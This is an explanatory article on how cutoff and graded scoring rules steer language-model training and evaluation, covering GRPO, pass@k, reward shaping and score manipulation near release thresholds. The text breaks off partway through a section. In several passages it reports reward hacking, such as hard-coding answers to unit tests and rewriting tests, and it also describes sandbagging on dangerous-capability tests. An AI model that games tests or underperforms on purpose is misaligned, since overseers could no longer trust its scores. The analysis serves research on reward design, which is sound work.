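# How pass/fail cutoffs and graded scores shape what AI models are pushed to do

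## What cutoffs and graded scores are, and where models meet them

A scoring rule turns a measurement of an AI model's work into a number or verdict that somebody acts on. Some rules use a cutoff, or threshold, so that only the side a result falls on matters, as with the pass mark on a driving test. Others produce a graded score, which rises with the measurement continuously or in many small steps, as with points on a school exam. Developers use both kinds to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and later to compare the trained models and decide whether a model is safe to release.

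Discussions of scoring often confuse the raw score, the scoring rule and the consequence. The raw score is the underlying measurement, such as seven tests passed out of ten. The scoring rule converts that measurement into a reward or a verdict. The consequence is what follows, such as an automatic adjustment to the model, a purchase, or a delayed launch. Separating them makes it easier to diagnose why a scoring system leads to bad behaviour, because a fault in each needs a different fix. The tests may be poor, the rule may set its cutoff in the wrong place, or the stakes may be so high that people would game any rule.

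### One program, ten tests

Programming supplies the cleanest example, because a computer can do the marking. Suppose a model has to write a program, and ten unit tests check it. A unit test is a few lines of code that run the program on one input and compare what comes out with the right answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define the raw score as the test-case pass rate:

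*r* = tests passed ÷ tests in total

With ten tests, *r* moves in steps of 0.1.

The usual rule for code gives a reward of 1 if the program passes every test (*r* = 1) and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a binary reward. A program that fails one test out of ten gets the same score as one that fails all ten. The cutoff can also be lower. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build whole web applications, counts a workflow as passing if at least 90% of its substeps succeed. The aim is to allow small errors but still require a workflow that almost fully works.

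Partial credit is the obvious alternative. In the simplest version, the reward is *r*, so passing seven of ten tests scores 0.7. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses tiers instead. A program scores 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed if it also prints something. The tiers are based on a breakdown of how programs fail, including crashing and printing nothing, and are meant to reward getting past each of those points.

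A cap stops the score from rising beyond some level. If passing eight tests earns the full reward, passing the ninth and tenth adds nothing. A conditional reward is a graded reward that a program gets only if it meets some requirement. Suppose the developer also wants fast code and scores speed from 0 to 1. If only programs that pass all ten tests receive the speed score, a fast program that fails a test gets no reward for its speed. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this design correctness gating.

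The four programs below pass 0, 7, 9 and 10 tests. All of them run and print something. The one that passes all 10 tests is slow, with a speed score of 0.4.

| Rule | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cutoff at 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share passed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Tiers, as in *SecureCodeRL* | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Share passed, with a cap at eight | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
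| Speed score, conditional on ten passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A program that passes nine of ten tests can earn anything from zero to full marks, depending on how it is scored. The tiers also show that cutoffs and graded scores can be combined. Each lower tier starts at its own small cutoff, and a program that passes no tests still receives 0.6.

### Rewards in training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. A complete answer produced this way is called a sampled answer. Researchers use the word "policy" for whatever picks the next action in a given situation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that for a language model, the policy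 is the model itself.

Reinforcement learning scores sampled answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring ones become more probable. Each answer usually gets a single score, after it is complete. The score can come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from another language model acting as judge. With checkable rewards (the literature's term is "verifiable"), an ordinary program checks whether the final number matches the known solution or whether the unit tests pass. This kind of check takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

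A lone reward of 0.7 is hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the problem was. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, gets round this by sampling several answers to one question and comparing each with the others. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and its central quantity is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. In Verma's example, four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than other methods use, because each answer is judged only against the other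 answers to the same question. Li and colleagues drew 16 samples per question.

If the four programs in the table form one such group, their average score under all-or-nothing marking is 0.25. The program with nine passes falls below that average, and training pushes it down exactly as hard as the program that passed nothing. When the same programs are scored by the share of tests passed, the average is 0.65, and the program with nine passes is above it, so training makes that program more probable. If none of the four programs had been perfect, all-or-nothing marking would have produced four zeros, a zero-signal group from which the model learns nothing.

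### Benchmarks and release decisions

After training, developers and outsiders compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The standard measure for code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers passes every unit test, so it applies a pass/fail cutoff to each answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, reported results on one benchmark by counting only complete solutions, not the share of tests passed.

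To estimate pass@k, a researcher generates *n* programs for a problem, counts the *c* that pass everything, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of *k* programs contains no correct one. With 20 programs of which 5 are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 72%. The two figures answer different questions. Verma reads pass@1 as reliability, what a user with a single try gets, and pass@k as a measure of what the model can reach at all. In Verma's own experiments, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points while pass@64 fell by about three.

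Benchmarks can also report partial credit. *ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) asked models to rebuild a missing file inside a real software project. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed every test on 37.57% of the files, and the same outputs passed 60.43% of the tests on average. The 37.57% comes from marking each file pass or fail, but for someone reading a leaderboard it behaves like a graded score, because each additional file that passes raises it slightly.

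Developers also set cutoffs for release decisions, based on what a model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reports preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet it. Unlike on a leaderboard, a high score here is unwelcome. Companies also face legal requirements, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

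### How a rule exerts pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a scoring rule favours one change in behaviour over another. It acts through four channels, which differ in who has to know about the rule: training updates, developers' choices, a model's knowledge of what its score will trigger, and a company's response to a requirement.

Training updates run automatically, with no person involved in each one. Each experiment by Li and colleagues made 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 sampled programs apiece, so one academic-scale run applied the reward rule to nearly 800,000 programs. A slight bias in the rule can become a habit of the model when it is repeated that often.

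Developers' choices work more slowly. A team trains several versions, tries several methods, and keeps whichever scores best on the chosen measure. The winner can depend on the scoring rule, as results from Hong and colleagues show. The smaller GPT-5 Mini, with a set of tools for exploring the project, passed every test on 38.78% of the files, compared with 37.57% for GPT-5 with the relevant code in its prompt. But GPT-5 had the higher average share of tests passed, at 60.43% against 58.39%. The benchmark has only 366 files, so the one-point lead on complete passes could easily be chance, but a leaderboard would still rank by it. Developers may also be tempted to pick the measure after seeing the results, which Verma calls "a reward hack on yourself".

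Knowing the scoring rule can change how a model behaves, but not every model knows it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that large models can reason about how people evaluate them. If a model has learned that a high score on a hacking test will bring restrictions or retraining, it may have a reason to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The same test would give it no such reason if the score had no consequences.

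When a company has to meet a requirement, its staff know where the cutoff is and what happens if they pass or fail. They often also choose the tests, the number of attempts and when to stop. Economists use the word "notch" for a point where a tiny change in the score makes the payoff jump, so staff with a score near a notch have a strong motive to nudge it. They could do this without fraud, for example by rerunning an ambiguous test until it comes out well.

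### When the score and the goal come apart

Ten tests cannot capture everything a developer wants from a program. They are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Wang and colleagues write *r\** for the true objective and *r̃* for the proxy, and call the difference, *r\** − *r̃*, the proxy gap. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues define it more strictly, as training that shifts probability towards answers that raise *r̃* while lowering *r\**. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

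Yang and colleagues retell the stock example, a boat-racing game. The developers rewarded an AI player for collecting items as well as for winning, and it circled a small area collecting the same items repeatedly without finishing the race. Language models do something similar with code. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes the example of models that hard-code solutions to pass unit tests. With ten tests, the program could be ten lines of the form "if the input is this, print that". A model working as an agent with access to the project's files may rewrite the tests.

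Some wrong programs pass without exploiting the tests. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, checked by hand one early model's passing programs on problems with only two or three tests. They found that 8 of the 12 programs that passed two tests were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three. Some of these problems only ask for a yes or a no, so a guess can pass. The researchers were not much worried, because the false passes made up less than 1% of all the two-test problems and barely changed the benchmark score. The same tests would be much worse as a training reward, because two out of every three programs reinforced on the two-test problems would have been wrong.

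Yang and colleagues argue that the choice of rule affects how much hacking a developer gets. They say a single reward at the end is harder to exploit than one with many parts, since each added part gives the model something new to exploit. That seems right, but no scoring rule can fix bad tests. The hard-coded program gets full marks under every cutoff and partial-credit rule in the table, and it would probably get a good speed score too, because it only looks up answers.

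The rules differ in what else they reward. The tiers give 0.6 to a program that prints one word and stops. Scoring by the share of cases passed rewards a program that handles the easy cases but fails the hard one, and a cap at eight removes even the small incentive to fix it. All-or-nothing marking gives an honest attempt that nearly succeeds the same zero as an empty submission. On question-answering tasks, right-or-wrong marking favours guessing over admitting ignorance. Anyone choosing or judging a scoring rule therefore has to ask where its incentives are strongest and which unwanted behaviour it rewards.

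## Calculating where a scoring rule puts its pressure

Anyone who knows roughly how a model's results vary can calculate before training begins where a scoring rule will push hardest. The calculations need simplifying assumptions, but they explain why a rule that works well for one model can do almost nothing for another.

### Gains near a cutoff and far from it

Suppose a model's raw score on a task runs from 0 to 100. The score varies from one sampled answer to the next and roughly follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The standard deviation measures spread: about two thirds of attempts land within *s* points of the mean. A cutoff rule pays 1 if the score reaches *c* and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the chance of passing:

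P(pass) = N((*m* − *c*) ÷ *s*)

where N(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Now raise the mean by one point, which slides the whole curve one point to the right. The only attempts whose reward changes are those that would have fallen less than a point short. The gain per point is therefore the height of the curve at the cutoff, which statisticians call the density:

gain per point = exp(−(*c* − *m*)² ÷ 2*s*²) ÷ (*s*√(2π))

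A graded rule that pays the score divided by 100 gains 0.01 per point wherever the mean is. With a cutoff of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the two rules compare like this:

| Mean score | Chance of passing | Gain per point, cutoff at 70 | Gain per point, score ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 65 | 31% | 0.035 | 0.01 |
| 95 | 99.4% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Under the cutoff, one more point is worth about 80 times as much to a model that averages 65 as to one that averages 40. The cutoff pushes harder than the graded score only when a model's average is within about 17 points of the passing line, between 53 and 87. A weak model gets almost no credit for improving, and a strong one already passes almost every time.

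A pass rate over many tasks softens this. Suppose the tasks vary in difficulty, so that the model's mean scores on them are spread around 40 with a standard deviation of 20. Raising every mean by one point now lifts the overall pass rate by about 0.007, close to the 0.01 gain in the graded score, because some tasks have means near the cutoff. But about two thirds of the gain comes from tasks on which the model averages between 55 and 73, so a developer who wants a better pass rate has an incentive to work on those and neglect the rest.

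### What happens to risky behaviour

Training can change how much a model's scores vary as well as how high they are. With a graded score that rises in a straight line, the spread doesn't affect the expected reward, which is always *m* ÷ 100. With a cutoff, doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 raises the chance of passing from 31% to 40% for a model that averages 65, because more of its scores are far enough above its average to pass. For a model that averages 75, the same change lowers the chance from 69% to 60%.

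In the formula for P(pass), one extra point of spread has (*c* − *m*) ÷ *s* times the effect of one extra point on the mean. At a mean of 65 the ratio is a half, so raising the mean still helps more. At a mean of 40 the ratio is 3, and doubling the spread raises the chance of passing from 0.1% to 6.7%, as much as raising the mean by 15 points would. A model well below a cutoff can therefore gain more from erratic methods that occasionally succeed than from steady progress, while a model above the cutoff gains from more consistent methods.

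Graded scores can also reward or punish risk if each additional test passed doesn't add the same amount to the score. With the cap at eight tests, a program that always passes eight scores 1. An approach that passes six tests half the time and ten the other half also averages eight passes, but it scores only 0.875 on average, because passes beyond eight add nothing to offset the runs that pass only six.

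### When two rules prefer different programs

How much an approach's results vary can determine which of two approaches a model learns. For example, on some kind of programming problem, a model might be able to write a cautious program that always passes 9 of 10 tests, or try an ambitious method that passes all 10 with probability 0.6 and only 5 otherwise.

| Rule | Cautious program | Ambitious method |
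|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.9 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cutoff at 90% | 1 | 0.6 |

The cautious method scores higher on the average share of tests passed, but the ambitious method scores higher under all-or-nothing marking. Lowering the cutoff by one test puts the cautious method ahead again. The ambitious method would have to succeed 80% of the time before it also led on the average share passed, so the average and the all-or-nothing rule rank the two methods differently at every success rate between 0 and 80%.

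Which rule is right depends on whether someone can check the result and try again. If they can, they need fewer than two ambitious attempts on average to get a perfect program, whereas cautious attempts never produce one. If they have to use the first result, they may prefer one known fault to a 40% chance of five.

Training reaches the same preferences one answer at a time. Suppose the model uses each approach half the time and the reward is the share of tests passed, so the group average is about 0.85. Training reinforces the ambitious programs that pass every test and suppresses the ones that pass five. If the model cannot tell beforehand which kind it will write, both updates act on its earlier choice to be ambitious. Ambitious programs average 0.8, slightly below the group average, so the model slowly comes to choose that approach less often.

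Passing all ten tests every time gets the highest score under every rule in the table, so the rules favour different behaviour only when a model can't do that, or can't do it yet.

### What binary rewards add up to over many questions

In training, the model faces thousands of questions and is better at some than others. With a binary reward, the average reward on a question is the probability *p* that a sampled answer is right. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that common training methods raise the average of *h*(*p*), where *h* is an increasing function that differs from method to method, so they do not all optimize the average of *p* itself.

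The simplest method, REINFORCE, multiplies each sampled answer's reward by the change to the model that would make that answer more likely. If the model gives an answer with probability π, that change is ∇π ÷ π, where ∇π, the gradient of π, points in the direction of parameter change that raises π fastest. The model also samples the answer with probability π, so the two πs cancel when we average over samples. This leaves the sum of ∇π over the right answers, which is ∇*p*, so REINFORCE pushes the model to increase *p* itself.

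GRPO's subtraction of the group average leaves the average update alone, because all the answers' probabilities must add up to 1 and a push that is equal for every answer cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation does change it. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so in a very large group the average update becomes

∇*p* ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*))

This is also the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*, whose derivative is 1 ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so GRPO performs gradient ascent on the arcsine of the square root of the success probability. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, from the same month, separately derives this objective and extends it to pass@k.

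Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and trains the model on the right ones, weighted equally. In effect it divides by the number of right answers instead of the number of samples, so the update becomes ∇*p* ÷ *p*, the gradient of log *p*. A developer can also train directly for pass@k, for which *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives the function 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The derivative of each function gives the weight the method puts on a small increase in *p*:

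| Success probability | REINFORCE | GRPO | Rejection sampling | Training for pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 | 14 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | almost 0 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole column. GRPO weights an extra percentage point of success five times as heavily on a question with 1% success as on one with 50%, and rejection sampling weights it 50 times as heavily. Training for pass@16 gives almost no weight to questions the model already gets right half the time, because 16 attempts at those almost always include a success.

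The rewards in all four columns are identical. A developer who has chosen a binary reward therefore still hasn't decided how to weigh progress on hard questions against progress on easy ones. That weighting is part of the scoring rule, and the training method sets it by default.

How much this matters is disputed. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to plain *p*. With a single question, every rising function has the same best answer, and a flexible enough model would do best under all of them by answering every question correctly. They compare the choice to picking between two standard error measures in statistics, where the better one varies by task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite side and argues for the logarithm. Its case starts from an identity:

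log *p* = −[(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² ÷ 2 + (1 − *p*)³ ÷ 3 + …]

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that *k* attempts all fail, so increasing log *p* means improving pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with less weight on each successive term. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method keeps as many terms as there are samples. It did at least as well as GRPO in every setting tested, and was up to 20 times as efficient when the model could make many attempts and a perfect checker picked out a right one. Davis and Recht object to the theory. They write that unless each question has exactly one right answer, log *p* lacks the statistical justification it has in ordinary supervised training. The experiments are a good reason to try the logarithm when users will sample many answers, but they don't show that it is the right objective for a product that answers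 once.

Small groups also shrink the differences. With 16 samples per question, GRPO's weight at a 1% success rate falls from 10 to about 4, and rejection sampling's falls from 100 to about 15, because most groups at that rate contain no right answer.

### Groups that teach nothing

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how much each group contributes to GRPO's training. If *k* of *G* answers are right, the update equals

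√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) ÷ *G*

times the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. With 16 samples, an even split gives a multiplier of 0.5, a single success gives 0.24, and a zero-signal group, with no successes or 16, gives 0. This seems to contradict the table, in which GRPO puts the least weight on evenly split questions. But the table gives the weight on each unit of improvement in *p*, and *p* is hard to move near 0 or 1. GRPO makes up for part of that difficulty, so its updates are still largest in the middle, only less so than those of REINFORCE.

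The chance of a zero-signal group is the chance that all the answers are right plus the chance that all are wrong:

P(zero signal) = *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

For 16 samples and a success probability of 1%, this is 0.99^16, or 85%. At 10% it is 19%, and at 50% it is about 3 in 100,000. The formula is symmetrical, so 85% of groups are also wasted when the model gets a question right 99% of the time. Adding samples reduces the waste slowly. At 1% success, a developer needs 69 samples per group for half the groups to contain a right answer.

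Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a realistic set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using records of 64 attempts at each by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. At ordinary group sizes, much of the sampling would be wasted, since the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups with 8 samples per question and 32% with 16. At 64 samples, the share falls to 17%. They call 11.2% of the problems silent at any group size because the model solved them in either none or all of its 64 attempts. That figure is slightly too high, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

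A popular fix called DAPO throws out zero-signal groups and samples other questions until the batch is full. This avoids wasting updates, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. It also doesn't help with questions the model never gets right, because no sampling method can create a gradient on them (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026).

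The same limit appears in a model of how success changes over a whole training run. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, whose strength is β. If each round of training finds the best possible model for that round, the odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), follow a simple rule:

new odds = starting odds × exp(1 ÷ (β√(*p*(1 − *p*))))

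where *p* is the success probability after the previous round. (The full version adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Take β = 1 and a question that the model starts out getting right 10% of the time. The rule gives 76% after one round, then 53%, then 45%, where it settles. The first round overshoots because GRPO's weight is larger at 10% than in the middle. Mroueh proves that every resting point lies above the starting probability, provided that the start is above zero. A question that starts at exactly zero stays there.

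Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with 16 samples per question and β = 0.1. Success on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but barely changed on questions that started at zero. The overall rise is much smaller than the formula predicts, since at β = 0.1 it takes any question with even 1% success to nearly 100%. The formula assumes that the model can adopt any behaviour and finds the best one each round, whereas the real model trained for a limited number of steps and was tested on questions it hadn't trained on. The formula predicts the direction of change, and what happens at zero, better than it predicts how much the model will improve.

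Graded rewards can give GRPO a training signal when pass/fail rewards give none. If no program passes all ten tests but some pass seven and others three, GRPO can still compare them by the share of tests passed. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a statistic that measures this, the fraction of questions whose sampled answers don't all receive the same reward. A developer can compute it for a pass/fail and a graded reward on the same samples before choosing between them. Only experiments can show whether the extra signal leads to more programs that fully work.

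Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, and so do rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. A gap of one hundredth pushes the model as hard as the gap between failure and success, as long as it is the only gap in the group. A small bonus for tidy formatting can therefore have a large effect when the answers in a group otherwise tie, so it is worth checking how often that happens. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that adding a penalty to the reward before normalization changes the group's average and standard deviation, and therefore the objective that training optimizes. They recommend adding the penalty after GRPO has computed the advantages.

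### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Since partial credit can change which behaviour scores best, it would be useful to know which extra rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this for tasks that unfold step by step. The theory describes such a task as a series of states, such as positions in a maze or drafts of a program. The developer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, that says how promising it looks. A step from state *s* to state *s′* then earns a bonus of

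*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem says that adding this bonus to any reward leaves the best policies exactly as they were. It also has a converse. For any other kind of bonus on steps, there is some task in which the bonus makes a worse policy look best, so nobody can guarantee its safety without knowing more about the task.

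The proof takes one line of addition. Over *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γ^(*T*−1)[γΦ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*_(*T*−1))]

Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends are left:

γ^*T*Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀)

If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the policies' order cannot change.

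The theorem explains a well-known failure. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for driving towards a goal, without penalising it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions in which every step loses 1 point and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so going back and forth forever scores more than reaching the goal. With potentials, the step back also loses the bonus of 3, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it would with no bonus.

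The same scheme works for a coding agent that edits a program in several rounds. Let the potential be the share of tests that the current draft passes, and let γ = 1. Going from 0 to 4 to 7 to 9 passed tests out of 10 earns bonuses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. On submission the potential drops to zero, which subtracts 0.9. The bonuses therefore cancel out, and the agent's total reward is the all-or-nothing reward for its submission.

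Partial credit on the final result breaks the condition this guarantee depends on. To give 0.9 to a submission that passes nine of ten tests, the final state would have to keep a potential of 0.9. The leftover term would then depend on what the model submitted, so it would no longer shift every policy's total reward equally. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in tasks that end, whatever remains of the sum at the end must not depend on the model's actions. Otherwise the ranking of policies can change, as it did when replacing the binary reward with the share of tests passed reversed the order of the cautious and ambitious programs. Final partial credit may still be a good idea, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

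Potential-based bonuses, though safe, have no effect in GRPO when γ = 1 and it scores only complete answers, as it usually does. All the answers in a group begin from the same state, so the bonuses add the same −Φ(*s*₀) to each answer's total, and subtracting the group average removes it. The bonuses can help only methods that credit individual steps.

Even where the bonus has an effect, the theorem covers only the best policy, not how training reaches it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this with small maze games in which an agent sees only part of the map. In one game, a line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from the goal. A potential based on the shortest safe path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. The cause was the rule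 that final states have zero potential. Halfway along the route, where the potential was about −0.5, stepping into the lava and ending the game earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses still summed to the same amount over a whole game, as the theorem requires, but an agent that is still acting almost at random responds to the immediate reward.

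The experiment also included a bonus that broke the theorem's condition by rewarding progress without penalizing retreat. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. Moving back and forth between two cells earned about as much reward as reaching the goal.

### Someone who can shift the score

The calculations so far leave out deliberate manipulation. Suppose a company can raise its model's reported score by *d* points at a cost of *d*² ÷ 20. Raising the score by 1 point then costs 0.05, by 10 points costs 5, and by 20 points costs 20. The calculation is the same whether the company spends the money on real improvement or on choosing favourable test conditions.

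First suppose the payoff jumps by 10 at a score of 70. A company that is *g* points short must pay *g*² ÷ 20 to reach 70, which is worthwhile if the cost is less than 10, so if *g* is less than √200, or about 14. Every company between 56 and 70 therefore moves up to exactly 70. Companies below 56 stay where they are because reaching 70 would cost more than they would gain, as do companies above 70, which have nothing more to gain.

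With a graded payoff of 0.2 per point instead of the jump, each company raises its score until the next point costs as much as it earns. The next point costs *d* ÷ 10, which equals 0.2 at *d* = 2, so every company moves up 2 points wherever it started.

| True score | Reported score, jump of 10 at 70 | Reported score, 0.2 per point |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 42 |
| 55 | 55 | 57 |
| 57 | 70 | 59 |
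| 69 | 70 | 71 |
| 85 | 85 | 87 |

The graded payoff raises every score by 2 points but keeps their order and the distances between them, so anyone who knows the incentive can subtract the 2 points. The jump in payoff at the cutoff leaves most scores accurate but makes them unreliable near the cutoff, where the pass/fail decision is made. A reported 70 could come from a model that deserves 57 or one that deserves 69. The jump also leaves an empty stretch below the cutoff and a cluster of scores on it. Economists call this cluster bunching and look for it in tax and exam data.

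The total amount of shifting depends very little on the shape of the rule. If companies are spread evenly over the 100-point scale, the jump of 10 moves them by an average of 1 point, and a slope of 0.1 per point, which also totals 10 over the scale, moves each of them by 1 point. But the jump concentrates the shifting in a few companies that make big, expensive shifts, so the total cost is about nine times as high as under the slope. When the shifting is real improvement, the slope produces the same amount at a much lower cost. These figures change if the companies aren't evenly spread, because a cutoff distorts only the results of companies near it.

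Doubling the slope of a graded score doubles everyone's shift. Doubling the jump at a cutoff from 10 to 20 widens the zone of manipulation only from 14 points to 20, because each further point is harder to gain than the last. Splitting the original jump of 10 into ten jumps of 1, spaced 10 points apart, gives each a zone of 4.5 points.

The jump also becomes weaker when a company cannot predict its final score. Suppose the official test adds random error with a standard deviation of 10, and the company gets only one try. A higher score now only improves its chance of passing, and the value of one more point is 10 times the density from the first calculation. That is at most about 0.4, so no company raises its score by more than 4 points. The company at 57 raises its score by about 2 points instead of 13. Companies just above the cutoff now have a reason to raise their scores too, for a margin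 of safety. Using test questions that nobody outside the evaluation team has seen would have roughly this effect.

Allowing retries removes much of this pressure. A model that averages 65 with a standard deviation of 10 passes a cutoff of 70 in 31% of single runs, but it passes 77% of the time if it gets four runs and only the best is reported. Retries also raise a graded score, since the best of four runs averages about 75. In both cases the company gains without changing the model, and limiting the number of runs does more to prevent this than changing the scoring rule. If scoring above the cutoff instead brings restrictions, as with tests of dangerous capabilities, then by the same arithmetic every developer or model up to 14 points above the cutoff has a reason to score lower.

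## Choosing a reward when the answer can be checked

Li and colleagues tested whether the extra training signal from partial credit leads to better programs by the end of training, and found that it mostly doesn't. The runs they compared differed only in the reward, so the result applies directly to the choice between a cutoff and a graded score.

### All tests, or a share of them

They trained three open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of competition and interview puzzles. Each run made 768 updates, with 16 programs sampled per problem, and went through every training problem about 14 times. Half of the runs rewarded a program only if it passed every test, and the other half rewarded the share of tests passed. Most runs used GRPO, and one pair used RLOO,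 which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

In the main setting, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with GRPO, partial credit took a clear early lead. The all-or-nothing runs then caught up. The final scores, in percent, were:

| Model and method | pass@1, all tests | pass@1, share | pass@16, all tests | pass@16, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
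| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On a single attempt, the two rewards scored about the same except on Qwen3-4B, where partial credit scored 2.2 points lower. With 16 attempts, partial credit did worse in all four settings, by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or seven to nine test problems. All four settings use the same test problems, so they are not independent confirmations. The results are good evidence that partial credit brought no large, lasting gain, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

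The main argument for partial credit is that it should help with problems too hard for an all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues found almost no sign of this on the training problems. In the main setting, the model solved 2,650 problems under both rewards and 774 under neither. It solved the other 97 under only one reward, 52 under one and 45 under the other.

The early lead might still matter to a developer who can only do a short run, though it was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suspect that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between partly correct programs when fully correct ones are scarce.

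### Why the extra signal didn't help

The rewards provided plenty of signal. Among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in them passed some tests but not all. Li and colleagues therefore examined what the signal pushed the model to do.

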